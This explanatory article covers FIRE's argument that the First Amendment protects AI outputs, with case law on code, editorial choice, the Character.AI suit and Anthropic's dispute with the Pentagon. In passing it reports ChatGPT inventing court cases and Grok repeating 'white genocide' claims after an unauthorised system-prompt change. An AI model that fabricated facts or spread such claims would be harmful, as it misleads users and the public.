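# Greg Lukianoff and FIRE's argument that the First Amendment protects AI outputs and tools

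## Who Lukianoff and FIRE are, and the First Amendment rules they rely on

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) is an American nonprofit organisation that defends free speech in court, before legislatures and in public debate. The historian Alan Charles Kors and the civil-liberties lawyer Harvey Silverglate founded it in 1999, as the Foundation for Individual Rights in Education, to help students and professors whom universities had punished for what they said. In 2022 it expanded its work to speech off campus and adopted its present name. Its president, Greg Lukianoff, is a lawyer whose best-known book is *The Coddling of the American Mind* (2018), written with the psychologist Jonathan Haidt. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, FIRE began to apply its view of free speech to generative AI, which produces text, images or sound in response to a user's prompt. Lukianoff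 has since testified to Congress on the subject.

The view rests on the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids Congress from making any law "abridging the freedom of speech, or of the press". The Supreme Court applied the same limit to the states in a series of decisions that began in 1925.

### What FIRE claims

FIRE's argument starts from the premise that "people, not technologies, have rights," as stated in *Artificial intelligence, free speech, and the First Amendment*, its explainer from about 2023. On this view, a chatbot has no more freedom of speech than a printing press. But people build and use technologies to communicate and receive information, so a law that restricts such a technology also restricts them. FIRE says only that no legal framework yet exists to decide whether a future AI with a mind of its own would have rights.

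The "people" include companies. Ashkhen Kazaryan of The Future of Free Speech, a think tank, starts from the same premise and lists corporations and other legal entities among the rights holders. The claim therefore applies to OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, as much as to someone who asks ChatGPT for a poem.

FIRE reasons that because law regulates human beings, one has to ask which people a given rule would affect, and it sorts them into three groups. Developers are the researchers, data scientists and engineers who build a model, the trainers who pick its data, and the ethicists who give it "guardrails" against harmful outputs. Dataset generators supply the material on which developers train the model, often without knowing it. They may include anyone who has posted on a public blog, solved a CAPTCHA (a puzzle for proving that a website's visitor is human) or labelled images for pay. Users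 write the prompts and use the results. FIRE's free-speech argument relies on developers and users. It claims no speech right in the output for people whose old posts went into the data, and it is hard to see what such a right would be, since they were not trying to say anything through the model. FIRE has no separate group for people who only read an output, although its phrase about receiving information covers them.

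FIRE limits its argument to expressive uses of AI. It excludes software that steers self-driving cars and automated scoring of job or college applications. This distinction is older than AI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Freedom of Speech* (2024), a guide for members of Congress and their staff, a court may first ask whether the government is regulating speech or non-expressive conduct. Speech includes words, photographs and video, the acts of creating and distributing them, and some conduct that carries a message, such as burning a flag in protest. A law aimed mainly at non-expressive conduct may not face any First Amendment test.

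For AI, this line has to be drawn between uses, because the same language model can draft a campaign speech and rank CVs. Only the speech falls clearly within FIRE's claim. For mixed cases, FIRE says the First Amendment applies "to the extent" that a tool serves an expressive purpose, which leaves much open to dispute. Megan Iorio, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, told a briefing of the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026) that some of what developers do to create chatbots is expressive, but that it does not follow that everything is speech.

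### How courts test a law

The First Amendment restricts the government but generally not private parties, so if OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse a request, the refusal does not violate anyone's constitutional rights. FIRE regards the refusal as the company's editorial decision, which anyone may criticise but the state may not override.

Government action includes statutes, prosecutions, and official coercion that pushes a private company into suppressing someone else's speech. FIRE's *Why we shouldn't let the government hit mute on AI speech* gives the example of a letter that Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, sent to OpenAI in July 2025. Bailey threatened an investigation after ChatGPT ranked Donald Trump lowest among recent presidents on antisemitism. No lawsuit followed, but FIRE argues that one such letter warns every developer that a politically awkward answer could lead to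 an investigation. Private lawsuits can also raise First Amendment issues, because a person who sues for defamation asks a court to enforce state law, and the defendant may argue that the Constitution forbids the court from doing so.

Lawyers also distinguish between coverage, which is whether the First Amendment applies to something at all, and protection, which is whether it overrides the particular law at issue. People often use "protected speech" to mean either one, but a court can find that the First Amendment covers something and still uphold a law restricting it. Much of the public debate over whether "AI speech is protected" would be clearer if people said which they meant.

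Once the First Amendment applies, how strictly courts review a law depends largely on why the law applies to the speech. A content-based law applies because of what someone says: its subject, message or viewpoint. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to such a law, which means the government must prove that it has a compelling purpose and has chosen the least speech-restrictive means of achieving it. Governments rarely succeed. A content-neutral law has some other aim and faces intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important purpose and does not allow the law to burden substantially more speech than necessary. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a rule on the volume of music at a bandshell in a public park. A town could likewise limit the volume of a loudspeaker at night, whether a person or ChatGPT wrote the words. If the town banned only AI-written criticism of the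 mayor, the ban would face strict scrutiny and almost certainly be struck down.

The current Supreme Court applied these categories in *Chiles v. Salazar*, decided on March 31, 2026. A licensed counsellor who offers only talk therapy challenged Colorado's ban on "conversion therapy" for young people. SCOTUSblog reported that the justices ruled 8 to 1 in her favor, holding that the ban discriminated against her because of the views she expressed. They sent the case back for the lower courts to apply strict scrutiny and strongly hinted that the ban would fail. The case did not involve AI, but it is evidence that a state gains little by describing a rule about words as a rule about treatment.

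FIRE's explainer claims more than this doctrine supports. It says that *any* government restriction on the expressive use of AI must satisfy strict scrutiny. That test applies to most content-based laws, but content-neutral laws and most restrictions on commercial speech, such as advertising, get the intermediate test. Some rules requiring businesses to disclose plain facts about their own products face an even easier test, and the explainer concedes an exception of roughly this kind. FIRE was more careful in a later statement on a California law against deepfakes (realistic AI-made imitations of a person's face or voice), saying that content-based restrictions require strict scrutiny "no matter how the expression is created". Under this version, which is easier to defend, the use of AI neither lowers nor raises the level of scrutiny.

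Finally, the First Amendment has a few exceptions for kinds of speech that the government has long been free to punish. FIRE names five and says they should apply to AI exactly as they do elsewhere. Incitement means urging imminent lawless action that is likely to follow. A true threat is a serious expression of intent to do violence to someone. Fraud is deception that cheats people, and defamation is a false statement of fact that damages a reputation. Speech integral to criminal conduct is speech that is part of carrying out a crime, such as an offer to sell stolen goods.

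Even within these exceptions, a legislature may not favour some subjects or viewpoints over others. In *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992), the Supreme Court struck down a local law against "fighting words", face-to-face insults likely to provoke violence, because it covered only insults based on race, religion and a few other subjects. By the same reasoning, a state may punish defamation that someone produces with AI, but it probably could not punish only defamation that embarrasses the governing party.

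### A false story about arson

FIRE illustrates the exceptions with an example about its own president, Lukianoff. Suppose a user has ChatGPT write a story in which Lukianoff burns down the FIRE office, then spreads it as if it were true. The First Amendment covers this because the user has published a piece of writing. The user can still be liable, because the story falsely accuses a real person of a serious crime and other people have read it. If a court treats Lukianoff as a public figure, he must also show that the user knew the story was false or recklessly ignored the chance that it was. That should not be difficult, because the user asked for the false story. In FIRE's view, the user is as liable as someone who wrote the story by hand.

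A court looks at what a person did with the output, so small changes to the facts change the answer. If the user had presented the story as an obvious joke about a free-speech lawyer with a can of petrol, readers would not take it as a statement of fact, and the defamation claim would probably fail. If the user had made a picture of himself attacking someone and sent it to that person to frighten them, the law of threats would apply, and again FIRE thinks the AI makes no difference.

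Whether the company that built the model is liable is a harder question, and FIRE's general answer on liability is "It depends." FIRE suggests that developers may be able to invoke Section 230, a federal statute that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, because an output relies on information the user supplied in the prompt. It warns that bills to withdraw this shield from generative AI would make OpenAI liable in the arson case for giving the user "exactly what they asked for". This argument is in some tension with FIRE's statement, elsewhere in the same explainer, that the attitudes developers build into a model may be their own editorial decisions. A developer who takes credit for shaping the answers will find it harder to convince a court that they are really the user's words. The two positions can perhaps coexist, since Section 230 is a statute and covers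 a narrower question than the Constitution does. But the arson example is unusually favorable to the developer because the user dictated the lie. The company's role would matter much more if a chatbot volunteered the same story in reply to an innocent question about Lukianoff.

The example does explain why FIRE advises legislators to begin with the law they already have. Coleman (2026) made this case for FIRE to a Kentucky legislative committee in *Artificial Intelligence and Freedom of Speech*. He argued that fraud, consumer-protection, defamation and civil-rights statutes already reach many of the harms people do with AI, and that these statutes are more likely to survive in court because they do not mention any technology. He contrasted them with rules that limit what a general-purpose chatbot may say, make users prove their identity before using one, or require government-written labels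 on AI-generated content. Where existing law has a gap, he would rather see a narrow amendment than a new regime for AI.

### Old rules for new media

FIRE is confident that these rules apply to AI because of how the Supreme Court has treated earlier inventions. The Court's record is less consistent than FIRE's remark that doctrine "does not reset itself after each technological advance" might suggest. In 1915, in a case about Ohio's film censors, the Court called showing films "a business pure and simple" and refused to treat it as part of the press. That ruling concerned Ohio's constitution, but it hindered film-makers for 37 years.

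The change came with the U.S. Supreme Court's *Joseph Burstyn, Inc. v. Wilson* (1952). New York had licensed the Italian film *The Miracle*, but after a cinema had shown it for about eight weeks, the state's education authorities withdrew the licence because they found the film "sacrilegious". The state's side argued that the First Amendment should not reach films, because studios make them for profit and because they have a special capacity for evil, above all among the young. The Court replied that newspapers are also sold for profit. It said that a capacity for evil might affect how far a community could control films, but could not take them outside the First Amendment altogether. The Court was distinguishing coverage from protection, though it did not use those words. It wrote that free-speech principles "do not vary" from one medium to another, and held that a state may not ban a film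 because a censor finds it sacrilegious.

The U.S. Supreme Court repeated that phrase in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), which concerned a California law that banned selling or renting violent video games to minors, with fines of up to $1,000. California argued that games were different because they are interactive, with the player taking part in the violence and deciding how it ends. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for five of the nine justices, replied that choose-your-own-adventure books had let children decide the plot since at least 1969, and that all good literature draws its reader in. The same arguments will probably be made about chatbots, where the user plays an even larger part.

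*Brown* also shows how strict scrutiny works. California admitted that it could not prove a direct causal link between violent games and harm to minors. Its main expert had found that the games' effects were about as large as those of violence on television, and had found the same effects in children who watched Bugs Bunny cartoons. Yet the state did not restrict cartoons, and it let any child have the games if a parent, or even an aunt or uncle, approved. The majority therefore doubted that California was really pursuing its stated purpose. The law was also too broad, because it restricted children whose parents did not mind the games.

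The most useful part of *Brown* for AI may be its rule on exceptions to First Amendment protection. A legislature cannot add an exception by weighing the value of some kind of speech against its harm to society. It needs persuasive evidence of a long tradition of banning that kind of speech, and no such tradition can exist for a technology a few years old. If AI is the next medium, a state that wants to restrict AI-generated speech because of its content must fit the law within one of the old exceptions or survive strict scrutiny. FIRE starts from the premise that AI is the next medium because it puts the burden of justification on the government before anyone has discussed how a language model works. Clay Calvert (2026), in *Speech Technologies Change, But Robust First Amendment Principles Must Not*, also relies on *Brown* to protect new communications technologies.

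Both precedents contain passages that help the other side. In *Burstyn* the U.S. Supreme Court said, just before the words about principles that do not vary, that the rules for films need not be exactly the same as those for other media, since each method of expression "tends to present its own peculiar problems". In *Brown* Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts, agreed that the California law was too imprecise to stand but objected to the majority's approach. He wrote that judges should not "jump to the conclusion" that a new technology is the same as something older and more familiar, and that legislators may understand its implications better than judges do. His opinion does not bind lower courts, but it is a reasonable statement of how many people feel about comparing a chatbot to a printing press.

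A more basic difficulty is that courts may not accept that AI output is anyone's speech, whereas in both cases the Court easily found that the medium communicates ideas. In *Burstyn* it had to decide whether the First Amendment covers films, but it thought it beyond doubt that they are a significant medium for ideas. In *Brown* California conceded that the First Amendment covers video games. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's death, a federal court in Florida said it was "not prepared to hold" that a chatbot's output is speech. FIRE filed a brief arguing that the ruling broke with the tradition of applying the First Amendment to new technologies, but that tradition alone may not persuade a judge who doubts that anyone is speaking. FIRE itself assumes that the model has no rights, so its argument needs a person who is speaking through the output or who has a right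 to receive it.

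## The rights of AI developers: computer code and editorial choice

The company that built a model is the most obvious candidate for the speaker behind its outputs. FIRE has two arguments that the company has First Amendment rights in those outputs. The first is that a model is computer code, which courts treat as speech. The second is that building a model involves editorial choices, like those of a newspaper or a parade organiser. The second argument is better, and it is the one FIRE makes in court.

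### Computer code as speech

In its explainer, FIRE says that courts settled long ago that computer code is speech, but it names no case. Lawyers who say this usually mean three appeals-court decisions from around 2000. FIRE cited none of them in its brief in *Garcia* (2025) or in its *Brief of Amici Curiae the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2026), which supports the AI company Anthropic against the Pentagon. Omitting them may be wise, because the decisions give developers less protection than the phrase "code is speech" suggests.

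In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it. US law then treated strong encryption as a munition. Officials told him he needed an export licence before he could put the source code, the version of a program that people write and read, on the internet. In May 1999, a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him 2 to 1. It reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations. The licensing scheme was therefore a prior restraint, a rule that makes people get official permission before they speak. It failed the separate test for prior restraints because officials had almost unlimited discretion and applicants had no prompt route to a judge. The panel stressed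 that it was not calling all software expressive, and it gave no opinion on object code, the version that a machine runs.

*Bernstein* is not binding precedent, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion in September 1999 when it agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel. The government then loosened its encryption rules, the rehearing never took place, and a district court dismissed what was left of the case in 2003.

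*Junger v. Daley* (2000) still stands. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on a website for his course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told him he could freely export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code but might need a licence for the electronic version. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment covers source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It compared code to a musical score, which is expressive even though most people cannot read one. Because code also makes a computer do something, the court chose intermediate scrutiny. The export rules had changed during the appeal, so the court sent the case back without deciding whether they would pass.

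Of the three cases, only *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) carried a restriction through a full intermediate scrutiny analysis, and the speaker lost. Eric Corley published a magazine for hackers, and its website had posted DeCSS, a program that removes the encryption from DVDs. Eight film studios sued him under a federal law against distributing such tools. The Second Circuit agreed with Corley that code is speech, in source or object form, but upheld an order that stopped him from posting the program or linking to it. The judges considered the order content-neutral because it targeted the program's ability to unlock films, regardless of what a reader might learn from the code. They found that preventing piracy was an important enough purpose and that the order burdened no more speech than it had to.

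*Junger* and *Corley* also give reason to doubt the explainer's blanket claim about strict scrutiny. A state that regulates what an AI program can do, regardless of any idea it conveys, could cite both cases to argue for intermediate scrutiny, which is easier to satisfy.

### A licence to publish model weights

An AI model also differs from the programs in these cases. Bernstein wrote Snuffle himself, and another cryptographer could read it and follow his idea. Engineers write the source code that trains and runs an AI model, but training produces the weights, the billions of numbers that determine what the model outputs in response to a prompt. Nobody can read the weights the way a cryptographer could read Snuffle, although researchers do study them with software.

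Suppose Congress required a Commerce Department licence before anyone could publish the weights of a very large model. A developer would argue, as Bernstein did, that this is a prior restraint on sharing research. The government would reply that weights are machinery. *Corley* helps the developer because the court held that the First Amendment covers object code, which, like weights, hardly anyone reads. A court might well find that the First Amendment also covers the publication of weights, but no precedent requires it to. The nearest real rule was narrower than this hypothetical one. In January 2025 the Biden administration required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but exempted weights that were already public. The Trump administration announced four months later that it would rescind the rule.

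The level of scrutiny would then depend on what triggers the licence. If the rule applied to models that can break into computer networks unaided, the government could compare it to the order against DeCSS. If officials could refuse a licence because a model's answers were too left-wing, the rule would be viewpoint-based and face strict scrutiny. A rule about models that explain how to make nerve gas is harder to classify. The danger is what people might do with the answer, but the answer is text, and a language model's function is to produce text, whereas DeCSS produced an unlocked film. This difference is the best reason to think that *Corley* might not apply to AI. Even a content-neutral licence would need clear standards, since one fault of the licensing scheme in *Bernstein* was that officials could decide as they liked.

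Another of FIRE's arguments, made about AI outputs, also fits this example. FIRE quotes Justice Antonin Scalia's warning: "License printers, and it matters little whether authors are still free to write." On this reasoning, it does not matter whether weights are speech, because the licence restricts a tool that people use to speak, and the First Amendment protects the whole process of making speech. This is probably a better case against the licence than arguing that the weights themselves are speech.

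Deciding whether code or weights are speech would not settle who is speaking in a model's output. A court could rule that weights are machinery and still hold that the First Amendment covers a poem the model writes, or rule that the developer's code is speech without attributing the poem to the developer. The code cases did not raise this problem because each person claiming the right had chosen the exact code he wanted to publish.

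### From parades to training data

Editorial choice deals with that problem more directly, because an editor can speak by selecting other people's words. In *Hurley v. Irish-American Gay, Lesbian and Bisexual Group of Boston* (1995), Massachusetts courts had ordered the organisers of a St Patrick's Day parade to admit a gay, lesbian and bisexual group that wanted to march behind its own banner. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed, reasoning that a parade's message depends on who marches in it, so the state was making the organisers express something against their will. The organisers had been lax about whom they let in, and the parade had no single theme, but the Court said that a speaker does not need a narrow, clear message to have First Amendment rights.

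*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) applied First Amendment protection for editorial choice to social media. Florida and Texas had limited how large platforms could remove or demote posts. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. But a majority explained that Facebook is engaged in expression when it chooses and orders posts for its main feed under its own content rules. Texas could not interfere merely to get a mix of views it preferred, even under intermediate scrutiny. The majority did not address feeds that respond only to what users do online, without applying any content standards.

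FIRE argues that AI developers are in the same position as parade organisers, who alter a parade by admitting a group. Developers alter what a model writes by selecting its training material, giving it feedback and fine-tuning it (training it further towards the behaviour they want). FIRE concludes that the output is expressive because expressive decisions affect it.

That conclusion needs more support. An engineer's choices also affect how a car corners, but cornering isn't speech. FIRE can correctly answer that a car does not produce sentences, but then the case for protection rests on the words a model produces rather than on the developer's choices. The organisers in *Hurley* also knew which group they were keeping out and what its banner said, whereas a developer selects a vast amount of text to build something that writes sentences nobody has seen before.

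How much developers choose is partly a technical matter. The fullest account in this litigation is the *Brief of Amici Curiae Center for Democracy & Technology* (2025), filed in *Garcia* by two digital-rights groups, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF). The brief begins with ELIZA, an early chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum programmed with rules about keywords. If a user mentioned "my mother", ELIZA asked about other family members, and if the user mentioned "my father", it asked about him. Weizenbaum could not have known everything ELIZA would say, because it often quoted the user, but he had written every rule it followed.

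Modern developers control their models' output less directly, and in stages. They choose the training data, and employees often label it, for example by marking images as sexual or not. Many developers write a model specification, a document of rules for the model's behaviour. OpenAI's prohibits giving detailed steps for making chemical or biological weapons. In reinforcement learning, people compare and rate draft answers against the company's criteria, and the ratings shape the model's later answers. A firm building a tool for lawyers might reward formal language, while one with a political aim could tell its reviewers to prefer answers critical of abortion. Finally, developers can use a system prompt to give the finished chatbot standing instructions, such as to be cheerful or avoid talking about politicians.

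CDT and EFF note that these choices get closer to the actual message as the process goes on. That makes the later stages better evidence of expression. A company that tells its chatbot to refuse questions about an election, for example, has made the kind of decision a newspaper editor makes. In a weaker example from the early stages, CDT and EFF say that some companies' image tools rated pictures of women as more sexual than similar pictures of men. They count this as an expressive choice even if the bias was unconscious, though it is odd to call something a choice when nobody knew they were making it.

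They illustrate system prompts with Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X, which in 2025 began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Someone had instructed it to do so, which supports their point that a person was behind the message. But Grok's maker, xAI, blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt, so the company did not want to claim the message as its own.

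CDT and EFF rely on *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), in which the Supreme Court treated a cable company's choice of channels as speech, to show that a speaker need not control every word. The case supports First Amendment coverage but gives little support for strict scrutiny, because the Court applied intermediate scrutiny to a law that made cable companies carry local stations, and it upheld that law in 1997. CDT and EFF accept that deciding whether chatbot output is speech does not settle the level of scrutiny.

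### Justice Barrett's question

Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the majority in *Moody* but wrote separately about algorithms. If people decide to remove posts supporting a certain candidate and build an algorithm to find them, she wrote, the algorithm only carries out their choice. She was less sure about a platform whose owners "hand the reins" to an AI tool and ask it to remove "hateful" content. She asked whether a human being has made an expressive choice if a language model determines what is hateful, but she left the question open. The judge in *Garcia* relied on that question when she declined to hold that a chatbot's output is speech.

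Opponents reject developers' claims that the First Amendment protects AI outputs. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for families suing Character.AI, said in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* that developers give a chatbot rough parameters and then "it's on its own". A brief described by TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, similarly argues that a model generates text by statistical methods, with no human intent behind it. The law professor Peter Salib has also argued that AI outputs are not protected speech.

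FIRE replies that Barrett wrote only for herself, about facts that were not before the Court, and left her own question unanswered. These points are correct, though a trial judge may still find her question helpful. FIRE's more substantial reply is that people never really give up control to the model. A model can classify posts as hateful only because people chose its training material, rewarded some of its outputs and corrected others. When it removes a post, it applies their standards, as Barrett's simpler algorithm would. FIRE also quotes a federal judge in Illinois, who applied the First Amendment to video-game algorithms because they "generated words and images its human creators intended".

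The word "intended" is a problem for FIRE. ChatGPT has invented court cases, which its developers did not intend. FIRE says in its own explainer that models often have properties that are hard to anticipate, and that some of their biases come from the data rather than a deliberate decision. If the developer's right depends on intention, it covers some outputs far better than others.

Megan Iorio's position that some, but not all, of what developers do is expressive fits this evidence better than either side's general rule. If OpenAI tells ChatGPT to present both sides of the abortion debate and it does, a law requiring it to take one side would override a choice made by people at OpenAI. If a user asks how long to boil lentils and ChatGPT says twenty minutes, it is hard to identify anyone at OpenAI who expressed a view on the cooking time. Iorio's approach would be difficult to apply, because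 courts would have to examine how a model came to give a particular answer, and often the developer could not tell them. FIRE's rule is easier to apply. It also lets FIRE point to the user, whose prompt it describes as a second source of expression in the same output.

### The difficulty with Section 230

Section 230 makes it hard for a developer to claim an AI output as its own expression and still be protected from liability for it. The statute protects a developer only for information supplied by "another information content provider," and it defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. FIRE describes an output as a collaboration between developer and user, but this does not solve the problem, because a collaborator is also a content provider under that definition.

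Social media companies have already faced this problem. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a mother sued after her ten-year-old daughter died attempting a "blackout challenge" that TikTok's algorithm had recommended to her. The Third Circuit reasoned that if choosing posts is the platform's own expression, as *Moody* suggests, then Section 230 does not protect TikTok from a claim about its recommendations. Other appeals courts have read the statute as giving platforms more protection. TikTok could at least argue that someone else had made the video, whereas the only other contributor to a chatbot's output is usually the person who typed the prompt.

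FIRE cannot easily argue that the same sentence is the developer's speech when a state tries to change it but only the user's when someone sues over it. It could keep both positions by applying them to different parts of the output. The immunity argument is defensible where the user dictated the lie, as in the arson example. Where the developer's own instructions produced the harmful part, the developer should rely on the First Amendment instead. That would often be enough. OpenAI, for example, won a defamation suit in Georgia in May 2025 under the ordinary rules of defamation.

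### Anthropic and the Pentagon

FIRE made its strongest claim for developers in 2026, in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic's contract terms barred the military from using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused and publicly explained why. On February 27 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that the company be labelled a "supply chain risk" and told military contractors not to do business with it.

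FIRE filed on Anthropic's side in both of the resulting cases, with EFF, the Cato Institute and two other groups. In their June 2026 brief in the California case, the groups argue that Claude's design is expression. Anthropic trains Claude on a written set of principles it calls a constitution, and the groups say the values in it reflect choices by Anthropic's staff. Making Claude "express ideas that Anthropic does not wish to express" would therefore be compelled speech, they argue, and subject to strict scrutiny even where the government cites national security. They also argue that officials punished Anthropic for its public statements.

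Retaliation is a much more familiar claim, and it does not depend on whether AI output is speech. If the Pentagon blacklisted a lorry manufacturer for criticising it, the manufacturer could sue on the same ground. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same without that speech.

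In August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on this claim in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon had accepted the same two restrictions for two years without calling them a security risk. It raised the designation only after the argument became public, and in its own memo it complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin did not decide whether the government had also discriminated against Anthropic's viewpoint. EFF acknowledges in *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) that she left open whether a company's choices about how people may use its technology are themselves protected speech.

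A month later, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld a parallel designation under a different statute, 2–1. Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the majority rejected the retaliation claim and thought it reasonable to worry that an overly constrained model might shut down during an operation. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

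The facts do not fit FIRE's design argument especially well. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the disputed restrictions were purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them. Dropping them would have changed what the Pentagon had promised, but not necessarily what Claude would write. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) argues that refusing to accept such terms, however principled, is not speech. FIRE's own example adds to the difficulty. In its brief, FIRE imagines Claude choosing targets, selecting weapons and launching missiles without human involvement, which looks much more like the self-driving cars that FIRE excludes from its theory than like an essay.

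The argument would be stronger if the Pentagon had demanded a differently trained model. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a web designer create wedding sites for same-sex couples, because each site would be her own expression. Özden (2026) argues in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make* that the decision probably gave Anthropic a further claim, independent of retaliation. To win on that claim, Anthropic would have to show that meeting the Pentagon's demand required new expression, such as rewriting Claude's constitution and training a model on it, and not just deleting two clauses from a contract.

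## The rights of users and readers, and the Character.AI case

If a court decides that a developer does not speak through its model, FIRE can still rely on the rights of the people who use it. A user may have a right in an output because they helped to make it or because they want to read it. FIRE says more about the first argument, but the second has better precedents.

### What a prompt contributes

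In its *Garcia* brief, FIRE describes chatbot users as active participants. They ask for a menu or a holiday itinerary, read the answer, and ask for changes, steering the output towards what they want. FIRE concludes that the output contains the user's expression as well as the developer's.

FIRE adds that courts protect the making of speech as well as the finished product. It relies on *Anderson v. City of Hermosa Beach* (2010), in which a tattoo artist challenged a Californian town's ban on tattoo parlours. The Ninth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects tattooing as fully as the tattoo itself, just as it protects both the writing of an essay and the essay itself. The town had a real interest in preventing infections, but a total ban went much further than necessary.

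*Anderson* also supports FIRE's argument in a way that its brief does not mention. The town had pointed out that the customer makes the final decision on the design. The court replied that customer and artist are both engaged in expression, and compared tattooing to painting on commission. Someone who describes a picture to an image generator resembles the customer, though imperfectly, because a tattoo artist has rights of his own and the court relied on the talent he brings to the job. Courts also disagree about how much protection creating speech deserves. FIRE acknowledges that in *Price v. Garland* (2022), a case about filming on national park land, the D.C. Circuit applied a lower level of scrutiny.

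A user's claim to authorship depends heavily on the prompt. A novelist who asks ChatGPT to correct the grammar in her chapter is still its author. A resident who asks for a speech against a new stadium, and lists the points to make, has at least supplied the position and the arguments. Someone who types "write me a poem" has supplied almost nothing, and could get a different poem by typing it again. If that person reads the poem aloud at a rally, the First Amendment covers the reading, as it would if the poem came from a library book. It is harder to say whether the First Amendment covers the poem while it exists only on the user's screen.

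### Salib's objection

The fullest argument that nobody is speaking at that moment is Salib's 2024 paper, *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*. Salib teaches law in Houston and advises the Center for AI Safety. He begins with developers. A game designer with a message works to keep the game on that message, whereas OpenAI's engineers want a system that can output nearly anything. GPT-4 can describe the mating habits of the western corn rootworm, which its makers presumably know nothing about. Training gives a model general values, but Salib compares this to bringing up a child. If a mother teaches her daughter to be kind and the daughter says "I love Aunt Jennifer", it doesn't follow that the mother likes Aunt Jennifer.

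Barthold (2026) has a good reply in *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom. Nobody knows every opinion on a library's shelves, yet the First Amendment protects the library. It also protected the parade organisers in *Hurley*, even though they let in almost anyone. Barthold adds that when Google's Gemini drew Black Nazis and Asian Vikings in early 2024, people blamed Google, which changed the system. He takes this as evidence that they saw the pictures as Google's opinions. This is good evidence for pictures that reflect a company's decision about diversity, but much weaker evidence that anyone at OpenAI is saying something about rootworms.

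Salib argues that asking a model for text does not make the output the user's speech. He imagines that Amber asks her friend Betty for a haiku about fettuccine alfredo, and Betty's poem mentions cream, which the traditional recipe leaves out. That mistake is Betty's, because Amber is only listening. GPT-4 actually wrote the haiku at Salib's request, and he thinks the same reasoning applies to a model's user. If Amber then chants the poem in the street, she adopts it as her own speech. Salib says safety rules would leave her free to do that, because they would only stop a model from producing certain text. He notes that the US Copyright Office used almost the same reasoning about whether users can own AI-written work.

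The freedom to adopt an output means little if the law prevents the output from existing. Hermosa Beach could not have saved its ban on tattoo parlors by letting people display the tattoos they already had. Copyright is also a doubtful guide, since it determines who may own a text, and the state can't suppress a text merely because nobody owns it. Salib answers that an AI model may be a tool for speech, like a loudspeaker, and that laws burdening such tools face a less demanding test than laws against speech itself. On this point, he and FIRE disagree more about the level of scrutiny than about whether the First Amendment applies.

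### The right to read

Amber's position as a listener is a stronger basis for FIRE's case than it may seem. *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) concerned a federal law that let the Post Office hold back "communist political propaganda" from abroad unless the addressee returned a card asking for it. Corliss Lamont, an American writer, sued over a copy of the *Peking Review* mailed to him. The Supreme Court struck down the law because it burdened the addressee's First Amendment rights, and did not need to find that the Chinese publisher had any. FIRE can argue by analogy that a language model's lack of rights does not settle what an American may read.

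In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), agents looking for evidence of illegal betting found three obscene films in a man's home. The Court overturned his conviction for possessing them and said that the Constitution protects the right to receive information and ideas. Barthold admits that the decision also rests on the privacy of the home, though he points out that people use chatbots at home too. *Stanley* gives suppliers less protection, since in *United States v. Reidel* (1971) the Court refused to extend it to a man who sold obscene material by post.

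Critics of the analogy with *Lamont* point out that people wrote the *Peking Review*. Barthold, who gives the fullest version of the listener argument, concedes that until recently people produced nearly all speech. He replies that the First Amendment also protects information for the sake of the person who receives it. A reader can judge a text on its merits whether it comes from a communist, a machine or an unknown author.

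He also considers the objection that a reader has a right only to whatever is left after the state has regulated the model. He answers with *Smith v. California* (1959), in which a Los Angeles bookseller had been convicted under an ordinance that did not require proof that he knew an obscene book's contents. The Court reasoned that sellers held responsible for the contents of every book would stock fewer of them, and the public would lose access to lawful books. Penalties that make OpenAI too cautious could likewise deprive readers of lawful answers. The argument is persuasive about the effect of such penalties, but a person had written every book in Smith's shop, and the Supreme Court has never decided a case about text that no person wrote.

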